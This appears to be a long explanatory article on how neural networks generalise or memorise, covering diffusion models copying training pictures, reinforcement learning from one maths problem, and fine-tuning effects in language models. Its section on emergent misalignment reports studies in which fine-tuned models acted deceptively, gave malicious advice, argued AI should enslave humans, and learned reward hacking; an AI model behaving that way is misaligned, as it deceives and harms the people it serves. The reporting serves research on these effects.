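| Copy the first bit, except for 110 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First and last bits are both 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First bit is 1 and middle bit is 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Last bit is 1 and middle bit is 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that prefers short formulas will choose one of the last three. It will then fit all four labels without exceptions but give a wrong answer for at least one unseen input. The error can't be detected from the data, because the same four labels would be correct if the chosen formula were the intended rule.

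With enough examples, a rule plus its exceptions is a shorter description of the labels than a full list of them. Suppose the rule takes 10 bits to state and each label is yes or no, so the list takes one bit per example. If the rule fits every label, it is shorter than the list from 11 examples. With one wrong label, the threshold rises to 14 because identifying that label takes extra bits, and with two it rises to 18. These figures leave out the few bits needed to state how many exceptions there are.

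Even then, the network cannot determine whether the exception is a mistake or a genuine special case. Either would have a high memorisation score, because a network trained without that example would follow the rule and predict the opposite label. A second example of the same kind would help to distinguish the two.

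## When does an image generator stop copying its training pictures?

A classifier that memorises its training examples can still label new inputs correctly, so memorisation is hard to detect from its answers. We can check whether an image generator is copying by comparing each output with the training pictures. Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise, are especially useful for studying this because a model that solved its training problem perfectly could only reproduce the training set.

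### The ideal denoiser

To train a diffusion model, we add random noise to a training picture and have the network estimate the original. The loss is the squared difference between the two, averaged over many pictures and noise levels. Several training pictures could have produced the same noisy picture, so the estimate that minimises the loss is an average of them, each weighted by the probability that it was the original.

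*On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) works through a case in which each "picture" is a single number and the training set contains only −1 and 1. For an input x and noise with standard deviation σ, the ideal denoiser returns tanh(x/σ²).

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the input is 0.5. If the original was 1, the noise was −0.5, or one standard deviation. If the original was −1, the noise was 1.5, or three standard deviations, which is about 55 times less likely. The original was therefore 1 with probability 0.982 and −1 with probability 0.018, so the ideal output is 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.96, close to the stored point at 1.

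To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves part of the way towards the denoiser's output, lowering the noise level at each step. Suppose the training set is just the numbers 1 and −1. If we halve the noise level at each step, the number being generated moves halfway to the denoiser's output. Starting from 0.5, it goes to 0.73, 0.87 and 0.93 and ends at 1. Every positive starting point ends at 1 and every negative one at −1. Real pictures also end at a training picture. As Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, the closer the noisy picture comes to one training picture, the more weight that picture gets, which pulls the result closer still.

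### Missing the ideal in a useful way

A diffusion model can therefore produce new pictures only if its network fails to learn the ideal denoiser. Chen trained two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay on the two-point problem and found that they learned a smoothed version of this denoiser, in which a straight line replaces the steep jump between −1 and 1. At σ = 0.5, for example, this line might cover inputs from −0.6 to 0.6.

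| Starting point at σ = 0.5 | Final result, ideal denoiser | Final result, smoothed denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

If the starting points are the training points plus noise of this strength, about 21% fall within the line's range and produce new numbers, while the rest still end up as copies. When the training points lie along a line in a higher-dimensional space, the smoothed model generates new points only on that line.

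The new numbers are useful if the real data include everything between −1 and 1, but they are all errors if −1 and 1 are the only real values. The two training points fit both cases equally well.

### Two networks with no training picture in common

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, tested how much real networks depend on their training pictures. They removed near-duplicates from a set of 80 by 80 pixel face photographs, drew two groups with no picture in common, and trained a U-Net with 7.6 million weights on each. They then started both networks from the same noise.

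| Training pictures per network | What the two networks generated |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of pictures from their own group |
| 1,000 | Pictures resembling a training picture, with distortions |
| 100,000 | Nearly the same new face |

With 100,000 pictures each, the two networks computed almost the same function, which therefore depended very little on the particular pictures used for training. From some starting noise, though, the networks diverged midway and produced different faces.

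The number of training pictures needed to prevent copying depends on the kind of picture, its size and the network. For bedroom photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, 20,000 pictures per group were enough for a convolutional network with 700,000 weights. Larger pictures needed more examples, but not in proportion to their size. When the networks grew with the pictures, going from 80 to 160 pixels a side took far fewer extra pictures than going from 40 to 80.

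Two networks can agree and both be wrong, as they would if both always drew the same grey square. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore also tested whether the networks' inductive bias suits photographs. They rearranged the pixels of 100,000 faces, all in the same way. An ideal denoiser would do as well on these as on the originals, since it could undo the rearrangement first, but the trained network did much worse. The bias evidently favours pictures in which neighbouring pixels are related.

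In another test, the pictures were discs that differed in only five ways: two for position, one for size and two for brightness. The network learned to preserve this variation, but it also let through some noise as waves along the disc's edge and across the background, which the best solution would remove. Networks trained on photographs use similar wave patterns, which suit photographs much better.

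### Good pictures first, copies later

How long a network trains also matters. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues trained U-Nets on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale face pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels. They counted an output as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

With 4 million weights, the network produced good pictures after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. It began copying its training pictures after roughly 300 steps per picture, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 pictures and 3 million for 10,000. Stopping training between these two points gives good pictures without copies. By the same arithmetic, with fewer than about 330 training pictures, copying begins before the output is good, so stopping early cannot help.

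The delay still grew in proportion to the dataset when Bonnaire and colleagues used every training picture at every step, so seeing each picture less often cannot be the only cause. They attribute the delay to the shape of the ideal denoiser, which becomes very irregular when there is little noise. In the two-point example, its slope at zero is 1/σ², or 4 when σ is 0.5 and 100 when σ is 0.1. Networks learn smooth functions first and need a long time to fit such steep changes. If the dataset is large enough, the network cannot represent the ideal denoiser and never copies, however long it trains.

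Studies disagree about how network size affects the safe period. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, which covered only networks with 1 to 16 million weights, doubling the width halved both times, so the smallest dataset for which early stopping works stayed about the same. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that the safe period shrinks as networks grow. A network of width 4,096 memorised over 95% of its data within 4,000 passes, while one of width 256 had memorised barely 10% after 100,000 passes.

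Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, trained networks with 3 to 201 million weights on up to 16,384 CIFAR10 pictures. Again, the training time before copying started grew in proportion to the number of pictures. Larger networks started copying sooner, but their best pictures before that point were better. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also improved the best pictures.

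The usual quality scores make it hard to tell when to stop training. They measure how closely a set of generated pictures resembles a set of real ones. Marion and Wu found almost no difference between scores against the training pictures and scores against test pictures, even after the network had begun to copy. Copying does show up in the denoising loss, which starts to rise on test pictures while it keeps falling on training pictures. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, found that this gap appears at intermediate noise levels.

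### New pictures from old patches

Kamb and Ganguli worked out what a convolutional network does when it cannot learn the ideal denoiser. They calculated the best denoiser possible when the network shares its filters across the picture and each output pixel depends only on a local patch.

The ideal denoiser uses the whole noisy picture to work out which training picture it probably came from. Under the restrictions, it estimates each pixel from only the surrounding patch, so patches far apart can match different training pictures. Because the filters are shared, a patch can also match one from anywhere in a training picture. The result is a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally.

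The simplest case has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and patches of three by three pixels. The restricted denoiser can produce any picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its patch. These pictures are easier to count for a strip of pixels with its ends joined and patches three pixels long, where each pixel must match at least one neighbour. A strip of six pixels has 20 such patterns, 18 of them new, and a strip of 12 has 324.

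This theory predicts the individual pictures a network generates. Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to the theory's formula and to trained convolutional networks, then compared the outputs pixel by pixel. The formula typically accounted for about 90% or more of the variation in the networks' output on digits, clothes, small photographs and faces. The only quantity they took from the trained networks was the patch size, which shrinks as the noise level falls.

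The small patches late in the process also explain the extra limbs that image generators are known to produce. Parts of a picture more than a few pixels apart develop separately, so nothing fixes the total number of sleeves or trouser legs. Given the same noise, the formula and the trained networks both produced three-legged trousers.

Many image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect one another. For one such network, the formula still accounted for about 77% of the variation, compared with 48% for the ideal denoiser. The network often seemed to turn the mosaic into a more coherent object.

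### How much a patch reveals

In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) derived when a restricted denoiser of this kind starts to copy. This happens when the patch around a pixel carries more information about the original picture than is needed to identify one training picture, which is the logarithm of the number of training pictures.

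Identifying one of 1,024 training pictures takes 10 bits of information. If a noisy patch carries 6 bits, about 16 pictures remain plausible, and the generated pixel is a blend of them. If the patch carries 12 bits, only one picture remains, and the pixel copies it. More noise or a smaller patch reduces the information, while doubling the dataset raises the number of bits needed by only one.

Patches can also be too small. In one test at a fixed noise level, patches 7 pixels wide removed noise best. Patches 5 pixels wide did not copy but left a poor picture, while patches 15 pixels wide restored a training picture perfectly but did badly on a new one. The best width is close to the width at which copying begins, and it grows slowly with the dataset, by only about 40% from 1,000 to a million pictures.

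Hunt and colleagues compared this formula with U-Nets that use attention and with transformers. The formula matched the networks best early in training, after 10 to 30 passes through the data, when it explained around 90% of the variation. The match then slowly declined. The theory leaves out other biases that the architecture or gradient descent might add.

### Where the switch lies

The most systematic measurements come from Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*. They trained U-Nets of several sizes on random subsets of four image collections, and estimated how much a generated picture reveals about which subset the network was trained on. From this they calculated a critical training-set size for each collection.

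| Pictures | Size in pixels | Weights in the network | Critical number of pictures | Increase if the weights double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 64 × 64 | 32 million | 603 | 27% |
| CIFAR10 photographs | 32 × 32 | 20 million | 1,330 | 33% |
| Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | 32 × 32 | 6.7 million | 1,093 | 24% |
| Faces (FFHQ) | 64 × 64 | 6.7 million | 485 | 40% |

On ImageNet, nearly all outputs were copies when the dataset was very small, about half were copies at a quarter of the critical size, and none were copies just above the critical size. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) also finds that, on CIFAR10 and photographs of churches, smaller U-Nets stop copying at smaller dataset sizes.

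A network that has stopped copying may still produce poor pictures. Just above the critical dataset size, the pictures were new but blurred, and they improved as the dataset grew. This fits the face experiment, where copying was replaced by distorted pictures at about 1,000 examples, but the two networks had 100,000 examples each when they produced similar pictures.

Pai and colleagues also fitted their formula to the three smaller ImageNet networks and used it to predict how a larger one would behave when trained on 250,000 pictures, more than in any earlier run. The larger network copied nothing, as predicted, and its quality score was within 15% of the forecast.

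These critical sizes depend on the length of training. Every network with a dataset near the critical size trained for 10,000 steps. Since copying starts later on larger datasets, longer training would probably raise the critical sizes in the table.

### How far this carries to classifiers

Marion and Wu argue that theories of classifiers cannot explain diffusion models, because a classifier can fit its training data perfectly and still generalise, while a diffusion model with a perfect fit can only copy its training data. A classifier's loss depends only on its answers for the training inputs, so many different functions can fit perfectly. In a diffusion model, noise can turn a training picture into any input, so the loss determines the best output for every input and has only one solution. Inductive bias can then only affect how the network deviates from that solution.

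The networks that learned to copy a single handwritten 7 were trained without noise, so both the identity and the constant function fitted the example. If noise is added to the input and the network must remove it, the ideal denoiser for a single picture is the constant function, and the identity has a high loss because it leaves the noise in.

Some of the findings also apply to classifiers. Local patches and shared filters reduce the number of examples that both kinds of network need, and larger networks of both kinds memorise sooner. In grokking experiments, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that the time a network takes to memorise its training data depends mainly on how much of its capacity the data fill.

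Comparing two networks trained on separate data is less informative for classifiers, because both could learn the same shortcut and agree on new pictures without learning the rule.

Early stopping can help a classifier when some of the labels are wrong, but in the grokking experiments it would have ended training while the network still relied on memorised answers.

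## Why can a pretrained language model take a general lesson from a few examples?

Most of the networks described so far started from random weights, so they had to learn everything about their task from the examples. A large language model starts a new task with weights already shaped by pretraining, in which it learned to predict the next word or piece of a word across a huge body of text. People can give it examples of the new task in two ways. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the examples, which changes its weights. In-context learning puts the examples in the prompt, the text the model receives as input, and leaves the weights unchanged.

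Pretraining changes which functions a model can specify in few bits. In the earlier description-length example, a rule took 40 bits to state, so it was shorter than a list of yes-or-no labels once there were 41 examples. Suppose a pretrained model can already compute 16 rules of this kind. Identifying the right one from the examples then takes only 4 bits, so the rule is shorter than the list once there are five examples.

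Hu and colleagues' GPT-2 model did badly on a block of sums withheld from training. They also wrote the rules of addition into the input and fine-tuned language models to recite and apply them step by step. With only 100 training examples, of numbers with one to five digits, the models learned to add numbers with up to 12 digits. The rules were already in the input, so the examples only had to teach the models to follow them.

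### Training on a single mathematics problem

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers the same problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the better answers more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how few problems this needs, mainly using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small language model specialised in mathematics. The table gives this model's percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and its average over six mathematics tests.

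| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 | 73.6 | 35.9 |

A different set of 7,500 problems gave an average of 36.7, almost the same as two problems did. The single problem in the table was about geometry, but the largest gains were in other subjects. Accuracy rose from 37.1% to 89.5% in algebra and from 24.2% to 83.9% in number theory.

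Another problem asks for the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The last step is to calculate the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, although the answer key has 12.8. The untrained model usually reached this step. Out of 128 attempts, 57.8% ended with 12.7 or 12.70, and 6.3% with 12.8.

Wang and colleagues say their results support the view that the model was already good at reasoning before this training. They also tested what the single problem contributes by changing the training signal. The reward makes answers that match the key more likely. A separate term, the entropy loss, encourages varied answers, whether or not they are right.

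| Training signal, using the sail problem | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Neither reward nor entropy loss | 39.0 |
| Reward only | 71.8 |
| Reward and entropy loss, answer key 12.8 | 74.8 |
| Reward and entropy loss, answer key 12.7 | 73.4 |
| Reward and entropy loss, answer key 4 | 57.0 |
| Reward and entropy loss, answer key 929725 | 64.4 |
| Entropy loss only | 63.4 |

Encouraging variety raised the score by 27.4 points without any information about which answers were right. Training with the absurd answer key 929725 gave almost the same result, because the model never produced that number and so never earned a reward. The wrong answer 4 did more harm because the untrained model sometimes gave it, so training could reward it, and the model learned to give it for this problem.

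Part of the improvement has little to do with mathematics. On one test problem, the untrained model copied out the question and then repeated a meaningless word without giving an answer. Wang and colleagues found that for some training problems the gain may come mainly from correcting the answer format, and that this also accounts for a large part of the gain from the 1,209 problems. The sail problem produced clear gains beyond those from format correction.

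The result held across different problems. Of 14 tried one at a time, 12 raised the MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points. Of the other two, one had a wrong answer key and raised it by 18 points, and one was too hard for the model and raised it by 9. However, the problems came from a ranking that required training on all 1,209 problems. Wang and colleagues also reported scores from the point in training where the model did best on the tests, so all the figures are somewhat inflated.

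How much one problem helps also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model of the same type, went from 22.4% to 40.2% on the six tests with the sail problem and to 42.8% with the 1,209 problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, went from 17.5% to only 19.0% with the sail problem and 19.8% with the full set. If the training mostly brings out abilities that a model already has, one problem should help about as much as many, and both should help little when the model has few such abilities.

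### Improvement after the problem is solved

Before step 100, the models were already solving their single training problem almost every time, yet their test scores kept rising. The average score rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the sail problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the geometry problem.

Variety matters at this stage, probably because of how the reward works. The model gives eight answers at a time, and training compares each with the average of the eight. If two are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If all eight are right, none is above average and the reward has no effect. Without the entropy loss, the test score hardly improved after about step 150. Adding it raised the score by 2.3 points on average, and making the model's word choice more random during training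 added another 0.8.

Very late in training, the model's answers to the sail problem mixed correct working with multilingual gibberish. Its answers to test problems stayed readable, and it still got 74% of MATH500 right. Training had spoiled its answers to only one problem, much as the networks in the previous sections could store an exception and still follow the rule.

Late improvement after a perfect fit resembles grokking, but Wang and colleagues consider it a different phenomenon because weight decay had no significant effect. That argument is not conclusive, since some networks grok without weight decay. A clearer difference is that a grokking network does no better than chance on new inputs when it first fits its examples, while this model solved 36% of MATH500 before this training began.

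### Old bird names

Fine-tuning on a few examples can also teach a broader lesson than the examples require. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, with three passes through 208 examples. In each example, the user asked for the name of a bird species, and the answer was a name used in the 19th century but no longer in use.

After this fine-tuning, the model often answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the 19th century. It gave 38 as the number of US states and described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In a similar experiment, fine-tuning the model to use the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia made it behave as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Selected experiments gave similar results on a range of open models, so the effect is not limited to GPT-4.1.

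In another experiment, the model had to learn that a number hidden in an otherwise random string indicated which US president to imitate. The training data left out some of the presidents. In some runs, accuracy on the missing presidents jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data, without a corresponding change in the training loss. Other runs never made this jump.

In the bird experiment, the model could remain a modern assistant, behave as if it were the 19th century on any topic, or do so only when asked about birds. Betley and colleagues explain the result with Bayesian reasoning, multiplying how plausible each behaviour was beforehand by how well it fits the data.

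The numbers in the table are invented. Before any examples, the modern assistant is 1,000 times as plausible as general 19th-century behaviour, which is 100 times as plausible as 19th-century behaviour for birds only. The modern assistant gives an old name one time in 100, and the other two do so half the time.

| Examples seen | Modern assistant | 19th century in general | 19th century for birds only |
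|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 28.4% | 70.9% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 98.2% | 1.0% |

Three examples are enough to rule out the modern assistant. But the general behaviour stays 100 times as likely as the birds-only behaviour no matter how many bird names the model sees, because both fit the names equally well. Only other kinds of example, such as a modern answer to a question about telephones, could change that ratio.

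The explanation therefore depends on why the general behaviour would be more plausible before fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues suggest that pretraining included many texts with 19th-century speakers, but none in which a speaker belongs to the 19th century only when naming birds. They also fine-tuned on few examples and used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights and keeps the original ones fixed, so the model probably had to rely largely on features it already had. They stress that they worked out this explanation after seeing the results, and that it does not predict how a model will generalise from a new dataset.

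### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

The best-known case of this kind came earlier in 2025. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to write code with security flaws without telling the user. On tasks unrelated to code, the model then argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. When the training data included a harmless reason for the flaws, such as a class on computer security, this broad misbehaviour did not appear.

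The Bayesian explanation fits this result. Flawed code without a stated reason is more likely to come from a malicious assistant than from a helpful one, but a helpful assistant would write flawed code for a security class.

If fine-tuning prefers the broad version, it should be cheaper for the network in some measurable way. Betley and colleagues, in the paper on bird names, cite a test by Turner and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice. They compared models that became harmful in general with models that gave harmful answers only on medical questions. For the same fit to the training data, the narrow version needed a larger weight norm, the measure of cost in the weight-decay account of grokking. A later paper by Soligo, Turner and colleagues also found the general version easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability, according to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues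 (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using five learning-rate schedules. A run that found one would have fitted the training data as well as the others but misbehaved less on other questions. They found no clear case. The difference between runs shrank as they tested the models on more questions, and in most cases the models misbehaved more broadly the better they fitted the training data. They varied only the schedule, so another method might still find a narrow solution.

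### Does the lesson spread by resemblance?

Other researchers doubt that the fine-tuned models take on a new character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether misbehaviour spreads mainly to questions that resemble the training data. They gave 822 questions to models before any harmful training and measured how far the models' internal activity on each question was from the average for the harmful training prompts.

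After the harmful fine-tuning, the models tended to give less harmful answers to questions that were further from the training data. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models without that training.

Changing the format of the training data but not its content, for example from advice to computer code, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with models that had only been told to act evil. Across four models, the correlation with distance averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 with the evil instruction. They conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch on a general evil persona.

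Some of these figures make the pattern look tidier than it is. Li and colleagues averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer of each network where the correlation was strongest, although they found the pattern in many layers. The average of −0.08 for the evil instruction covers values from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. In every training set except insecure code, more open-ended questions were closer to the training data, so distance partly measured how much freedom a question gave the model.

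A lesson may spread furthest when a model learns it in a setting close to its usual one, such as while playing a character that resembles its default character. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model under an instruction to play a particular character, then measuring how far the new behaviour stayed confined to that character. It reports that the behaviour spread more widely if the character's answers had first been trained to match those of the default character. In one test, the model learned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. With the earlier training, the measure of confinement fell from 34.6 points to 2.0 for a character called Competitor.

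*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found a regular relationship between how often a fine-tuned model showed a trained behaviour on familiar kinds of question and how often it did so elsewhere. Misbehaviour spread more when fine-tuning changed only earlier layers than when it changed only later ones.

The effect can also depend on details that seem irrelevant. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples seemed to remove misbehaviour almost at once, but much of this came from differences in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misbehave and recover repeatedly. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow data have such broad effects.

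A model can generalise broadly even from data that are neither harmful nor false. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on defensible answers to economics questions, with the answers leaning either left or right. The model's views moved in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, while its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point. Putting the same kind of examples in the prompt also shifted its views in that direction, but less than fine-tuning did.

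### A test that separates rules from resemblance

Dasgupta and colleagues designed a test to distinguish a learner that applies a rule from one that compares new inputs with stored examples. The test adapts experiments from psychology, and their film-review experiment in the first section was one version of it. Each object has a colour and a shape, and its colour determines its invented name, which is "dax" for green and "fep" for purple. After seeing a few objects, the learner has to name a green circle.

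| Condition | Objects shown | Rule learner | Resemblance learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Could use either feature | Undecided |
| Zero shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | Dax | Undecided |

The third condition distinguishes a learner that uses a rule from one that goes by resemblance. Both a diamond and a circle are feps, so shape cannot determine the name, and a rule learner uses colour. For a learner that goes by resemblance, the green circle is equally close to a dax and a fep, because it shares one feature with the green diamond and one with the purple circle. Dasgupta and colleagues measure reliance on examples as accuracy in the zero-shot condition minus accuracy with partial exposure. For the film reviews, the difference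 was about 54 points.

They did not test people. They report that people typically follow the rule in the third condition and would probably use shape in the first, because earlier studies found that people tend to name objects by shape. Other psychological research has found that people use both rules and resemblance.

They checked their measure on learners whose behaviour they already knew, using points on a plane instead of coloured shapes. A linear model, which can only draw a straight boundary, relied on a rule, and a Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity, relied on examples. Small neural networks trained from scratch fell in between, and wider ones relied more on examples.

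On photographs of celebrities, image networks of many widths and depths did worse with partial exposure than in the zero-shot condition, or at best no better. In one test, a network had to recognise blond men as men, having seen none in training. It was right 60.2% of the time when the training data included blond women (partial exposure), and 75.1% when Dasgupta and colleagues removed them (zero-shot). The blond women were consistent with the rule the network had learned without them, but seeing blond hair only on women made it less likely to recognise a blond man as a man.

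### Examples in the weights and in the prompt

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used the partial-exposure test to compare two ways of giving a transformer examples. They first trained small transformers from scratch on artificial objects with two features.

- In one version, the examples were part of the training data, so the network had to store what it learned in its weights. It always followed the rule.
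- In the other, they first trained the network to answer from examples in its prompt, using tasks that either a rule or resemblance could solve. They then put the test examples in the prompt. The network chose the two possible names about equally often, as a learner that goes by resemblance would.

The first result differs from the one on points in a plane, where networks that stored the examples in their weights relied partly on similarity to those examples. The two studies used different kinds of network and input, so it is unclear which caused the difference.

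Chan and colleagues then tested language models pretrained on ordinary text. The examples, given only in the prompt, used words for colours and shapes as features and nonsense words as names. Because a model might already prefer one feature, the researchers compared each result with a control in which both features were equally predictive. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, used the predictive feature more often than in the control, which is evidence that it partly followed a rule. Models with 7 billion and 1 billion weights did so less, and the smallest behaved almost entirely like a learner that goes by resemblance.

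Size alone did not explain the difference. When Chan and colleagues trained larger transformers on the artificial objects, the models did not rely more on rules. But a transformer trained on prompts that could only be solved with a rule went on to apply rules to new prompts. Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language contains many patterns that are easier to predict with rules, and that only larger models learn to use rules from them. On this explanation, pretraining gives a model ready-made rules and also teaches it to look for a rule when it sees a few examples.

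### When a model recalls a task it has seen

The examples in a prompt may come from a task the model saw during training or from a new one. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) predicts when a transformer will treat a prompt as a familiar task. In one of its three experiments, each task was an urn with its own mixture of coloured balls. The prompt listed balls drawn from one urn, and the network had to predict the next ball.

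They compared the network with two ideal strategies. The memorising strategy assumes that the urn is one of those in the training data. The general strategy assumes that any mixture is possible.

Suppose a model was trained on only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%, and its prompt contains six red balls and four blue ones. The mostly red urn is 81 times as likely as the other to produce this sequence, so the memorising strategy gives the next ball an 89% chance of being red. The general strategy adds one to each count and predicts 7/12, or 58%. The memorising strategy predicts better if the balls come from one of the training urns, but the general strategy does if they come from a new urn with 60% red balls.

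Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks behaved like one strategy or the other, with a fairly sharp switch between them. They predicted the switch from a formula for the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising:

η = γN^(1 − α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's loss is than the general strategy's on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and general strategies, estimated by compressing the code and data each needs. α, β and γ are fitted to the network's behaviour. The network's prediction is an average of the two strategies' predictions, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on memorising.

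The first term grows with training, while the second stays the same. Early on, the simpler strategy has the advantage, so the network generalises. Later, the better fit of the memorising strategy can outweigh its complexity, and the network stops handling new urns well. This is the reverse of grokking, where the network memorises first. Unlike the rule in the arithmetic tables, which fits every training example, the general strategy here never fits the training tasks as well as memorising them does.

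More training tasks delay the switch for two reasons. The memorising strategy becomes more complex because it has to store every task, and ΔL becomes smaller because the two strategies give similar predictions when there are many tasks. The delay grows faster than the gap in complexity. If α were 0.5, doubling the gap would make the switch take four times as long. If the two strategies' predictions became almost identical, the switch might never happen.

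The formula predicted the networks' outputs closely. In an experiment on fitting straight-line relationships, it accounted for 97% of the variation on average, and in a classification task it agreed with the network 92% of the time. For the urns, the rank correlation was 0.97. Wider networks memorised more, which appeared in the fitted formula as a smaller penalty for complexity. These were small transformers trained on tasks where only two strategies were plausible. Wurgaft and colleagues also consider their link between a strategy's compressed size and how complex it is for a transformer too simple.

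Another explanation is relative learning speed. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) studies a one-layer model in which separate parts memorise and generalise. Each part learns more slowly when the other has already reduced the loss, so the faster part takes over. The paper does not rule out a role for limited capacity or establish whether the explanation holds for large models, where memorising and generalising are harder to tell apart.

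Ordinary text contains far more kinds of task than these experiments do. In Wurgaft and colleagues' account, this variety makes it harder to memorise every task, which would favour general strategies for reading a prompt.
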